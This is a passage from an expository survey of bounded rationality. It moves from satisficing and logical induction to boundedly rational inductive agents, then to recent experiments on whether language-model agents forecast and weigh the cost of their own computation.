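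When there are several things to consider, a satisficer can set a separate standard for each. In Thorstad's example, a traveller wants a hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. The traveller may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely acceptable one for $149. The traveller saves effort by not weighing price against distance, but sometimes ends up with the worse room as a result.

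### When a simple rule can do better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that such rules are more than inferior substitutes for optimal methods. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) argue that whether a strategy is rational depends on the environment. They call a strategy's fit with its environment *ecological rationality*, measured by outcomes such as profit or predictive accuracy. A strategy can do well on this measure without following from the axioms of expected utility.

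Artinger and colleagues agree that optimising sets the standard, and that satisficing usually does worse, when an agent knows every possible outcome and its probability. They think this changes when the best action is too hard to compute, as in chess, or when no one can list everything that might happen. Savage himself gave planning a picnic as an example of a problem to which expected utility theory doesn't apply. In such cases, they argue, a simple strategy can do better than a complex one.

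One reason is that a complex method has to estimate more from the same data. Suppose a feature raises a house's price by $1,000 on average, and prices otherwise vary with a standard deviation of $5,000. An estimate of the feature's effect based on ten sales is typically off by about $1,600, while someone who ignores the feature is off by only $1,000. With 100 sales, the estimate's typical error falls to $500, and using it becomes better than ignoring the feature. Ignoring information can therefore improve a prediction even with unlimited computing power.

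A defender of the standard theory would reply that we should combine the estimate with sensible prior beliefs about how large such effects usually are. With the right prior beliefs, this combination does at least as well on average as either method. Artinger and colleagues' case is strongest where no one has a good basis for such beliefs.

Das mentions a contest in which Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that a satisficing method matched or beat more sophisticated statistical procedures. He argues that the simple method must have either drawn conclusions in a better way or had better information about the environment built into it. In either case, a designer who knew it was the best available method should use it. He also suggests that some of these simple rules may be bounded-optimal for a human brain that has many other tasks.

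### Choosing the standard

A satisficer needs a standard, and someone has to choose it. Simon asked how the seller could rationally set a minimum price. Thorstad points out that a satisficer also needs an order in which to examine options and a way to adjust the standard when nothing meets it. People often think about these choices too, so he concludes that satisficing does not end the regress.

How much this matters depends on how good the standard has to be. Suppose that offers for a house are equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, that waiting for each offer costs $200 and that the seller can't go back to an offer after rejecting it. These are the average results of different minimum prices:

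| Minimum price | Sale price | Offers needed | Left after waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $15,000 | 1 | $14,800 |
| $15,000 | $17,500 | 2 | $17,100 |
| $17,000 | $18,500 | 3.3 | $17,833 |
| $18,000 | $19,000 | 5 | $18,000 |
| $19,000 | $19,500 | 10 | $17,500 |
| $19,500 | $19,750 | 20 | $15,750 |

The best possible strategy here is also to take the first offer above a fixed price. That price is $18,000, because one more offer would improve on it by $200 on average, which is exactly the cost of waiting for that offer. Simon's $15,000 would be the best minimum if waiting for each offer cost $1,250. So an observer who sees a seller accept the first offer above some price can't tell whether the seller is optimising.

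Any minimum between $17,000 and $19,000 costs the seller at most $500 compared with the best one. A seller already in this range has little reason to think harder about the minimum, and even less to think about how much thought it deserves. In cases like this the regress is harmless, because each further level of thinking is worth less than the one before.

The seller still has to know roughly what offers to expect. If no buyer would pay more than $14,000, a seller who insisted on $18,000 would never sell. Simon's satisficer lowers the minimum after a run of poor offers, and so would eventually sell without knowing the range in advance. This is an advantage of satisficing when the designer's assumptions may be badly wrong.

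Thorstad also separates satisficing as a method from satisficing as a standard of what is rational. The philosopher Michael Slote described a seller who accepts a satisfactory price even though a higher one is available with no extra delay or risk. Thorstad thinks this is irrational, because the seller could at least give the extra money away. He answers the regress by judging an action and the thinking behind it separately, each by whether it was the best available. So it can be rational to look for a hotel by satisficing, but irrational to book the room this leads to. He argues that people face only the few levels of decision at which they can choose how to think, so there is no infinite series.

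### Evidence that would favour one answer

Artinger and colleagues want researchers to compare strategies on cases that weren't used to design them. A fair comparison would give an optimised program and a simple rule the same data and computation, then gradually make the new problems less like the old ones. If the optimised program stayed ahead, that would support bounded optimality as a guide to design. If a small change put the simple rule ahead, the designer would do better to rely less on assumptions about future problems. Russell and Subramanian's 7 percent gain came from a sequence tested on the arrival pattern it was designed for, so it doesn't show how the sequence would perform if that pattern changed.

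Experiments could look at how people change their standards. A seller who knows the range of offers in the example above learns nothing from a low one, so an optimising seller would keep the minimum at $18,000 however many offers fell short, while Simon's satisficer would lower it. If the cost of waiting rose from $200 to $1,250, the optimiser would lower the minimum to $15,000 at once, but a satisficer who responds only to disappointing offers would lower it later or not at all. The experimenter would have to tell the sellers the range of offers, because a seller who didn't know it could reasonably take a run of low offers as a sign that the minimum was too high.

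## Learning to choose well when the answer cannot be computed

A seller who doesn't know what offers to expect can learn from the ones that arrive. Some theorists base an account of rationality on this kind of learning. They judge an agent by whether it learns to do well over a long series of problems, rather than by whether it runs the best program for its machine, which is the standard in bounded optimality. For example, an agent that can't compute a remote digit of π may still learn what a bet on such digits is worth.

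### Prices for unproved statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to beliefs about mathematics. Its reasoner gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it each day, while a slow process proves more and more theorems. The paper treats each probability as a price. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 70 percent, anyone can buy or sell a share in it for 70 cents. The share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise.

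The buyers and sellers are *traders*, programs that respond to the prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its trades for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its net worth on day *n* is

*W*(*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₙ),

where *T*ᵢ is its trade on day *i*, including the cash it paid or received, and *W* is any way of calling statements true or false that fits the theorems known by day *n*. A trader *exploits* the prices if these values, over all days and all such *W*, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices. In other words, no fast trading program that risks only a limited loss can make unlimited profit.

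Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader can buy one share a day and gain 50 cents on each once the proof appears, so these prices violate the criterion. A trader can also profit without knowing whether a statement is true. If the statement and its negation together cost 80 cents, buying both guarantees a payout of $1.

Only a logically omniscient agent can guard against every Dutch book, and this criterion requires less. A reasoner that meets it may still lose 40 cents by betting that 8,051 is prime, but it can't keep losing forever to a fast program that exploits a pattern in its mistakes.

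Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probabilities of any such reasoner become coherent in the limit. The reasoner also learns patterns before it can prove them. If a fast program lists theorems one by one, the probability that the reasoner gives the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows, even if the proof takes far longer than *n* days to find. And if some digits of π are too remote for any fast program to predict, the reasoner learns to give each possible value, from 0 to 9, a probability of about 10 percent.

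Traders could exploit statements about the prices themselves. One example is "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". The sentence is true and worth $1 if its price is below 50 cents, and otherwise it is false and worth nothing, so a trader that bought below 50 cents and sold otherwise would profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues prevent this by requiring trades to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

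### What logical induction costs

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion. On day *n*, it combines the first *n* traders on a list into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. The *k*th trader, with a budget of *b* dollars, gets a weight of 2^−(*k*+*b*). For the thirtieth trader with a budget of $1, this is about one in two billion, so the proof limits that trader's profit only to about $6 billion, a finite but weak bound.

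The algorithm's running time depends on the order of the list, so it has no definite value, but Garrabrant and colleagues call it "abysmal". They also prove that no program can calculate how long the reasoner will take to become confident of any given theorem. With such a program, we could decide whether any statement was provable by waiting until the calculated day and checking the statement's price, but no program can decide provability in general.

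The algorithm also can't concentrate on the statements that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues offer it as an ideal to which researchers could compare practical methods, and don't intend it for practical use.

Later work has questioned parts of this ideal. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) objects that logical induction takes a formal theory as given, and so can't explain why we should trust that theory. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes an approach that estimates a quantity from arguments about its structure instead of relying on methods that have predicted well so far. Still, *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to statements an agent has neither proved nor disproved.

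### Promises, tests and choices

Oesterheld and colleagues say that maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities fails as a way to choose well, because the agent has to judge what would happen if it took options it doesn't take. If it wrongly believes that an option is bad, it avoids the option. A bet on the reward the option would have brought is then never settled, so no trader can profit by correcting the mistake.

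Their own theory uses only rewards the agent actually receives. In each round *t*, the agent sees a finite set of options, takes one and gets a reward *r*ₜ between 0 and 1. It also gives an estimate *e*ₜ of that reward. The agent has a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program that outputs a *recommendation*, which is an option to take, and a *promise* *h*ₜ, which is the predicted reward for taking it.

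A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions. One is that it does not overestimate its rewards on average in the limit:

(1/*T*) Σ (*e*ₜ − *r*ₜ) ≤ 0 as *T* → ∞,

where the sum runs over rounds 1 to *T*.

The other condition is that the agent *covers* every hypothesis on its list. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round in which the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. It may do this a finite number of times for no reason. To keep rejecting the hypothesis forever, it must test it by taking the recommended option in some set of rounds *M*. The hypothesis's record is

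Σ (*r*ₜ − *h*ₜ), taken over the rounds in *M* up to round *T*,

and this must go to minus infinity over the rounds *T* in which the agent rejects the hypothesis. So the agent can't ignore an attractive promise forever without trying it, and it can't keep rejecting a hypothesis whose promises hold up.

Without the promises, an agent that follows whichever hypothesis has earned the most per test can favor a worse hypothesis over a better one, as Oesterheld and colleagues show. Suppose that each option is a number between 0 and 1 and the agent receives the number it picks. One hypothesis always picks the largest. A worse one picks the smallest number above ½ if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tests the better hypothesis only when every number is below ½, the worse one will seem to earn more. Promises prevent this because the better hypothesis can promise exactly the largest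 number available and always deliver it.

### The bet on π

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π. Oesterheld and colleagues use digit number 2ᵗ in round *t*, so by round 100 the digit is at about position 10³⁰. They assume the agent can't predict these digits better than chance. No one has proved this, but no one knows a fast way to predict them either.

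The ban on overestimation does not determine the choice. An agent could always bet on the digit, estimate 0.5 and be right on average.

Now suppose we add the hypothesis "take the sure payoff and expect 0.6". The sure payoff is always 0.6, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 however often the agent tests it. The agent can then reject it only finitely many times, so from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least 0.6. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.6 on average. Choosing the digits yields only 0.5 on average, so the agent has to take the sure payoff in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

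If the sure payoff is 0.4 instead, covering the corresponding hypothesis isn't enough, because the agent could keep taking the 0.4. It also has to cover the hypothesis "bet on the digit and expect 0.49". Each test of this hypothesis adds 0.01 to its record on average, so the agent can't reject it forever and must eventually earn at least 0.49 on average. The same argument works for 0.499 and so on, so the agent's average must approach at least 0.5. The hypothesis "bet on the digit and expect 0.5" would be less useful, because its record would go up and down like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin.

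When the sure payoff varies, these hypotheses together require an estimate of at least the higher of 0.5 and the sure payoff. If half of the rounds offer 0.6 and half offer 0.4, the agent must average 0.55. To do so, it must bet on the digit when the sure payoff is 0.4 and decline the bet when it is 0.6, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

### The offer that pays only if refused

The same conditions handle the offer that pays 1 if the agent's program rejects it for a sure ½, and 0 if the program accepts it. A logically omniscient agent that chooses deterministically would face a contradiction, because whichever option it knew it would take, the other would be worth more.

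A boundedly rational inductive agent can learn to refuse an offer without estimating its value. Following the hypothesis "take the sure payoff and expect ½" always earns the predicted ½, so the agent must eventually earn at least ½ on average. Accepting the offer always pays 0, so the agent must learn to refuse it almost always.

The agent can't refuse every time, though, because the hypothesis "accept the offer and expect 1" promises more than the agent's estimate of ½. The agent has to keep testing that hypothesis, and each test loses ½. If it tests in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it loses 50 in the first 10,000 rounds and 500 in the first million. The average loss per round falls from 0.005 to 0.0005, but the total grows without limit.

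Machine-learning researchers often use a different standard, low *regret*, which compares the agent's reward with what other choices would have earned. No deterministic agent can achieve low regret here, because the offer it refused would always have given a higher reward. An agent that randomises can achieve it if nothing in its environment can predict the result. Oesterheld and colleagues don't want a theory of rationality to depend on unpredictable randomisation, and they show that minimising regret can lower the agent's reward.

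In one of their examples, a predictor knows the probability *p* that the agent will take option A. A pays ¼ + *p*/2, and B pays *p*/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A gets ¾ and has a regret of ¼, since B would have paid 1. An agent that always takes B gets ¼ but has no regret, because A would have paid the same. A deterministic boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take A.

### Building the agent with an auction

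Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one. Each hypothesis has an account, and in every round it bids the reward it promises or its account balance, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. It then deducts the bid from the winner's account and adds the reward received. Every account receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit.

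Suppose that "bet on the digit and expect 0.9" starts with a balance of 2, and "take the sure payoff and expect 0.6" starts with 1. The overconfident hypothesis wins at first, but it pays 0.9 for a reward that averages 0.5. After a few rounds it will usually have too little left to bid 0.6. The other hypothesis then wins, and its balance holds steady because it pays 0.6 and gets 0.6 back. The allowance occasionally lets the overconfident hypothesis win again, so the agent keeps testing it. Balances never fall below zero, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance.

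The agent needs only slightly more computation than its hypotheses. If each hypothesis takes at most a constant multiple of *g*(*t*) steps in round *t*, the agent can run in about *g*(*t*) × *q*(*t*) steps, where *q* grows without limit but as slowly as the designer likes.

The agent needs more computation than its hypotheses unless it eventually either estimates the maximum reward or has only one option. If the agent could run within the same limit as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict the maximum reward of 1 for it. The agent would then reject that hypothesis forever without testing it.

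### What the agent is guaranteed to earn

Several results hold for every boundedly rational inductive agent that covers all efficiently computable hypotheses. If a fast program can, in each round, compute a value *L*ₜ and find an option certain to yield a reward of at least *L*ₜ, then the agent's average reward in the limit is at least the average of *L*ₜ. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends that option and promises *L*ₜ, as in the π bet.

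Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as protection against Dutch books in the limit. An agent that can decline each time and keep its money will on average end up with at least that much. But as the tests of the self-referential offer show, the agent's total loss to an opponent may still grow without limit, as long as the loss per round goes to zero. Logical induction gives stronger protection in this respect, because it limits the total profit of any efficiently computable trader with limited possible losses.

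The agent also learns the value of lotteries. If each round includes an option that pays a random amount, and a fast program can compute the mean, the agent eventually earns at least that mean on average. The same holds for payoffs that are fixed in advance but look random to the agent, such as remote digits of π. They count as random if no program within the agent's computing limit can pick out rounds whose payoffs average more or less than the computed mean. The agent therefore learns to use expected utility where it can, and the theory does not have to assume it.

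### Two agents in a game

When two such agents play each other repeatedly, each one's average payoff in the limit must be at least its *maximin* payoff, which is the most it can guarantee with a fixed move. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a pair of agents whose play comes as close to that pattern as desired.

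In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Each player can therefore guarantee at least 0.2 by defecting. Two agents could both cooperate in 90 percent of rounds, which earns each at least 0.54 on average, and estimate that they will earn 0.5. They still have to test the hypothesis that defecting earns 1, but they do so only when the other agent also defects. Each test then earns 0.2 instead of the expected 1, which lowers the hypothesis's record by 0.8.

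This works only because the agents coordinate their tests. If an agent tested defection while the other was cooperating, it would receive the promised 1, and if that kept happening, it could no longer reject the hypothesis. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that some standard learning methods always end in defection here. Their theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but near-constant defection is possible too, and the theorem doesn't show which outcome independently designed agents would reach.

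### How much the guarantees are worth

All these guarantees hold only in the limit. An agent could choose badly for its first billion rounds and still meet both conditions, because no finite number of mistakes affects a long-run average.

Learning in the auction can take a very long time. In one version, the *i*th hypothesis on the list receives an allowance of 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. If the tenth hypothesis starts with nothing and has to outbid an estimate of 0.5, it needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to accumulate enough. With an allowance of 1/(√*n* × *i*²), which also meets the theory's requirements, it needs only about 660. But the larger allowance permits more overestimation, up to 0.12 per round on average over those 660 rounds, compared with 0.02 for the smaller one. A designer can therefore speed up testing only by accepting a weaker limit on the agent's errors. How much an opponent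 could take from an existing language model would have to be measured separately.

The theory also accounts only for the reward in the current round. It therefore gives an agent no reason to spend an unrewarded round sharpening a tool, even if doing so would increase its reward in every later round.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, propose markets that can handle such sequences. At each step, programs bid for the right to act and collect the reward, and the winner pays the previous holder. A program might buy this right for 0.5, sharpen the tool and sell the right for 0.8 to a program that can use it. The sale rewards the first program for sharpening the tool, even though the tool has not yet produced any reward. This depends on competition among later buyers, since a lone buyer could pay much less than the sharpened tool was worth.

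Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also describe a market that divides the world into separate goods, so each program has to value only the goods it uses. They give no experimental results, and they note that finding the right prices in such markets is often intractable.

Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can prescribe the best use of ten hours on a particular computer for every problem, or the right odds for a bet today on an unproved conjecture. They require only that the agent learn to make good choices eventually. Bounded optimality sets a standard for a fixed machine and a finite lifetime, but only for a specified set of environments, and someone still has to find the best program. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent is much easier to construct, but their theory gives no basis for faulting any single decision the agent makes.

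## Whether AI agents weigh the cost of their own computation

Theories that assume an agent's computation is costly or limited predict its behaviour only if the cost or limit affects its decisions. For a language-model agent, it often doesn't. The operator (the person or company that runs the agent) pays for every token. Unless something passes that cost on to the agent, it has no reason to economise, even on a trivial question.

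### How costs reach an agent

The simplest way is for the operator to set a hard limit on tokens or tool calls, which the software enforces by stopping the agent. Like the agent restricted to ten divisions, an agent under such a limit has a reason to use its computation well but no reason to leave any unused.

A developer can penalise an agent for each token it generates during training, as De Sabbata and colleagues did. The penalty ends with training, but the agent keeps the habits it learned. This is close to bounded optimality, since the developer has already settled the trade-off between performance and computation.

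The operator can also state a penalty in the prompt, for example that each search takes a tenth off the agent's score. The agent then has to compare the penalty for a computation with the computation's expected benefit, as metareasoning requires. This works only if the agent tries to maximise the score described in its instructions.

Some operators may prefer to keep the decision away from the agent. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program that decides how many tools to give an agent before it starts work, so the agent doesn't weigh their cost itself. The program goes down a list of tools ranked by relevance, and is trained to compare stopping with the best result from any longer list. A simpler rule would add the next tool only if its expected gain, divided by its cost, met a threshold set by the operator. Like the one-step lookahead described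 earlier, that rule stops too soon when a task needs two more tools and neither is any use alone. In a simulated customer-service test, the program reduced the number of information-gathering tools from 7 to 4.4 on average, with about the same success rate.

### Forecasting the cost

An agent can weigh the cost of its computation only if it can foresee that cost. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell how much more a task will take. It used five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The four environments were Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), Search-R1 (answering questions that take several searches), SWE-bench (repairing real software) and Warehouse (managing stock over 24 simulated weeks).

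Each agent first worked through a task with no budget limit. Lin and colleagues then replayed the record up to each step and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model had to give a range or answer that it could not finish within a set budget.

Agents that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at forecasting. The correlation between the two was about 0.35, so one accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in the other. It is unclear which forecasts this correlation covers, because the paper refers to the ranges in one place and to the yes-or-no forecasts of success in another. On the search questions, Opus succeeded most often, but its ranges contained the true figure only 23.1 percent of the time, compared with 36.5 percent for Sonnet.

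In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated what they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that ended in failure, they still forecast success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Even a good forecaster can't always tell early on which runs will fail, which explains some of these wrong forecasts. But the forecasts became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

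Halpern and Pass assume that an agent can reasonably estimate what resources each program uses and what it achieves. These agents mostly could not, though training helped. A small Qwen model learned to predict whether a Sokoban run would succeed with about 90 percent accuracy, up from 25.5 percent. Its predicted ranges improved less, and even after further training they contained the true value only 47 percent of the time.

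Even the untrained forecasts could save money. Stopping each run at the first forecast of failure would have cut the tokens used by failed runs by 28 to 64 percent, depending on the model, but it would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 40 fail. Halving the cost of the failures saves $20. If stopping early also loses three successes, it is worthwhile only when each success is worth less than about $6.67. The reported savings leave out the tokens used to make a forecast at every step.

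*BAGEN* measures whether agents can predict costs. It doesn't show whether they would act on their predictions, because nothing in the original runs depended on how much the agent spent.

### Deciding whether to build a tool

Some computation is useful only later. For example, writing a reusable script takes more work than solving one problem, so it is worthwhile only if similar problems come up again. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested whether models take this into account.

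In one test, sixty items of eight types arrive one at a time. The agent can claim up to three types, and each claim earns one point for the current item and one for every later item of the same type. Three of the types make up 85 percent of the items on average, but the agent knows only that there are eight types. On the test's sequences, an agent that claims a type the second time it appears averages 43.0 points, while one that claims types as soon as they appear averages 34.6.

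Wang and Xu presented the same sequences in four ways. The items were either coloured balls or maths problems, and with the maths problems the agent had to make a claim by simply saying so, by writing code that nobody checked, or by writing a script that had to work. The table shows the percentage of claims that each model made the first time it saw a type:

| Model | Coloured balls | Maths, no code | Maths, unchecked code | Maths, working script |
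|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 33 | 99 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 0 | 92 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15 | 29 | 85 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 0 | 39 | 100 |

The models usually waited to see which colours came up again when the task involved balls, but they almost never waited when they had to write working scripts. Both GPT models ran without written reasoning, which may have affected their results.

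Claiming a type the first time it appears isn't clearly a mistake for an agent that doesn't know how Wang and Xu built the sequences. If the agent considers every mix of frequencies equally likely, it can expect 37.0 points from waiting for a second appearance and 36.7 from not waiting. The change in behaviour between versions is harder to justify. If the models had taken the effort of writing code into account, they should have become more reluctant to claim a type, but they became less reluctant.

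Wang and Xu also added a stated deduction of up to 24 points per claim. A common type appears about 17 times, so even one of these usually isn't worth claiming when the deduction is 20 points. The models' choices changed with the deduction in the version with balls, but not when a claim required code.

Wang and Xu suspect the cause is training on unrelated coding exercises, where a script is never useful again. They also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the version with balls. Its share of claims at first sight fell from 74 to 6 percent, and it did equally well when coins or arrows replaced the balls. The training made no clear difference when the items were maths problems.

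### Giving the agent the probabilities

To decide whether a computation is worthwhile, an agent needs to know both its cost and what it is likely to achieve. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) presents a method that estimates the relevant probabilities and puts them in the agent's prompt along with the costs. The agent then decides whether to keep exploring or commit.

In the simplest test, one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can commit to a box at any time or check boxes first, but each check multiplies the eventual prize by a fixed factor. Suppose the boxes have a 60, 30 and 10 percent chance of holding the prize. If each check halves the prize, the agent should commit to the most likely box immediately, for an expected prize of 0.60, because the best plan that includes a check has an expected prize of only 0.45. If each check reduces the prize by only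 a tenth, the agent should check the most likely box and then, if it is empty, the next most likely, for an expected prize of 0.86.

When the prompt included the probabilities, Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed what Ding and colleagues give as the optimal policy in 94 of 100 games. Its average reward was 0.625, close to that policy's 0.649. Without the probabilities, it followed the policy in only 23 games, but no agent could reliably do so. When the model had the probabilities but couldn't reason in writing, it followed the policy in 20 games. So weighing the costs took computation too, which the experiment did not count against the model's reward.

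Ding and colleagues then tried two more realistic tasks, where the probabilities had to be estimated. In one, the same model could answer factual questions from memory or search for a relevant text first. Searching multiplied its reward by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. The model was right 22.6 percent of the time if it never searched and 57.8 percent if it always did, so for an average question, searching is worthwhile if the factor is above about 0.39.

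The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it knew the answer, so Ding and colleagues corrected it statistically, using other questions. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.62 to 0.03. With the corrected figure in its prompt, the model searched much more often when the penalty for searching was low than when it was high. Without the figure, the penalty had only a weak effect, and the model often answered if it could produce a plausible answer and searched otherwise. Adding the figure raised the average reward only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293.

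The other task was to read a data file in an unknown format. The agent could test individual features of the format first or run its code on a guess, and each action carried a penalty that reduced its reward. A small separate model predicted the format from the file's name. Without these predictions, the agent always tested before running any code, even after training with penalties of varying size. With the predictions, the trained agent guessed more often when the penalty for running code was relatively small, and its average reward was 0.268 instead of 0.259. Training with penalties can therefore produce the same behavior whatever their size if the agent lacks good estimates of what it stands to gain.

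### Spending a fixed budget

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, work with hard limits on tokens and tool calls. Their method, budget-aware tree search, keeps several partial lines of reasoning open and repeatedly chooses one to extend. After each step, the language model estimates how much progress the step made and updates that line's value. If a fraction *r* of the budget remains, the chance of extending a line is proportional to

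value^(1/*r*).

If two lines have values of 0.8 and 0.4, the search picks the better one two thirds of the time when the whole budget is left. When a quarter is left, the exponent is 4, so the odds are 16 to 1 and the search picks the better line 94 percent of the time. The search explores widely at first and concentrates on the most promising line as the budget runs out.

Li and colleagues compared this tree search with running independent attempts until the budget ran out and taking the most common answer. On four sets of questions that require several searches, GPT-OSS-20B with five tool calls gave exactly the right answer 33.8 percent of the time with tree search and 19.4 percent without it. Independent attempts needed 20 calls to reach 33.4 percent. With ten calls, a tree search that picked lines at random scored 21.5 percent, below the 26.8 percent for independent attempts. Adding the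 value estimates raised the tree search's score to 30.9 percent, and also accounting for the remaining budget raised it to 38.8 percent.

An agent can get much more out of a limited computation budget if a program manages how it is used. But the program normally keeps searching until the budget is gone, even if it already has a good answer, because it selects where to use the next call without checking whether that call is worth making.

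### Controllers for reasoning

*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines *overthinking* as continuing to reason when the expected benefit of more computation no longer exceeds its cost, and *underthinking* as stopping while the expected benefit is still greater. Both depend on the model as well as the question, because a problem that is trivial for one model may take another a long time.

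The controller is a separate model with four billion parameters. After each step of another model's reasoning, it either lets that model continue or adds a short instruction to be concise, go straight to the solution or conclude. During training, the controller receives a reward of 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one. Correct solutions also receive a bonus of up to 0.5 for being shorter than the other correct attempts.

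This reward determines how much accuracy is worth giving up for a shorter solution. Suppose the longest solution is certain to be right and so earns 1. The shortest earns 1.5 if right, which makes it the better choice when its chance of being right is more than 80 percent. Doubling the maximum bonus lowers this threshold to 67 percent.

With the smaller bonus, the controller raised the average accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on four maths and science tests from 53.3 to 59.0 percent and shortened its output by 47 percent. It also worked on models it had not trained with, raising Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 71.0 to 74.1 percent and cutting its output by 54 percent. The original reasoning evidently included a good deal of overthinking, some of it harmful, which fits the earlier finding that models can abandon correct answers as they continue reasoning.

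Doubling the bonus shortened the DeepSeek model's reasoning further but reduced its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 56.7 to 30.7 percent. Without the controller, the model scored 50.0 percent. A user who mainly wants right answers would call this underthinking, but the controller may only have been following the trade-off between accuracy and shorter reasoning set by the larger bonus.

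General-purpose models did worse as controllers. GPT-5.6-Luna cut the DeepSeek model's output on a set of maths problems by 54 percent, but accuracy fell from 85.2 to 76.4 percent. Qwen-3.8-Flash more than doubled the output and lowered accuracy to 71.4 percent.

The Meta-Reasoning Agent in *Thinking Before Thinking* uses a controller to manage longer projects. In each cycle, the controller updates a short account of progress, proposes next steps, judges which is worth the resources it would use given the remaining budget, and assigns the work to other model calls. This resembles metareasoning, but the controller judges the value of computation qualitatively instead of calculating it.

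### Paying for the controller

A controller uses computation too. Wen and colleagues include the tokens their controller writes in the output lengths they report, although the training reward didn't count them. The controller also has to read the other model's reasoning, which adds to the running time but not to these token counts. With both models on a single graphics processor, answers took 57 percent less time on average than without a controller, and at least 49 percent less in each of the six combinations of model and test. The controller therefore saves time even when its own running time is included, though these figures leave out the computation used to train it.

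Whether the Meta-Reasoning Agent's elaborate controller improves results depends on the size of the budget. *Thinking Before Thinking* compares the agent with a simpler one that has the same workers but chooses each step in a single call. The controller's calls count against the same allowance as the workers' calls. On ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its code, Opus 4.8 was allowed 400 calls and passed 56.6 percent of the tests with the elaborate controller, compared with 62.7 percent for the simpler agent. With 1,200 calls, the elaborate controller was ahead, 67.2 percent to 65.3 percent.

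The largest gain on ProgramBench came with GPT-5.5, which passed 71.5 percent of the tests with the Meta-Reasoning Agent's elaborate controller and 63.7 percent without it. But the simpler agent used only about 18 percent of its 1,200 calls, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used at least 89 percent, so each additional percentage point took more than 100 extra calls on average. Stopping early would be sensible if a point were worth fewer calls than that. Neither agent had a figure for how many calls a point was worth, so we can't tell from these results which of them stopped at the right time.

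### Which theory fits best

Most of the agents in these experiments look like programs whose stopping habits come from training. Bounded optimality gives the best general account of such agents, provided we don't assume that their programs are optimal. It explains how an agent can apply a habit that suited its training to situations where it doesn't fit, as Wang and Xu suggest for scripts. But this explanation is easy to misuse, because almost any habit would be the best one in some imaginary training environment, and developers don't publish enough about how they train agents for outsiders to check it.

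Satisficing better describes the question-answering agent that lacked corrected probabilities. It often took the first plausible answer, and its standard for "plausible" hardly changed with the cost of searching. Halpern and Pass's model and metareasoning fit best in the three-box game, where the agent had the search cost and the probabilities and could reason at no cost.

None of these experiments varied a stated price for the agent's own reasoning tokens, which would be the most direct way to tell the theories apart. The experimenter would first make a model answer after different amounts of reasoning to measure how accuracy rises. Suppose accuracy is 60 percent after 1,000 tokens, 70 after 2,000, 75 after 3,000 and 77 after 4,000, and a right answer earns $1. The model would then answer similar questions at different token prices, with the cost deducted from its score. If it weighs the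 cost, then among these four lengths it should use 4,000 tokens at 1 cent per thousand, 3,000 at 3 cents and 2,000 at 7 cents.

A satisficer would stop at the same level of confidence whatever the price. An agent with a fixed habit from training would also ignore the price in the prompt, but its stopping point should move if the developer retrained it with a different penalty, as happened with Wen and colleagues' controller. If a hard limit were raised from 5,000 to 20,000 tokens, an agent that already stops at 3,000 because of the price should still stop there, while an agent that uses all the tokens it is allowed would reason for longer.

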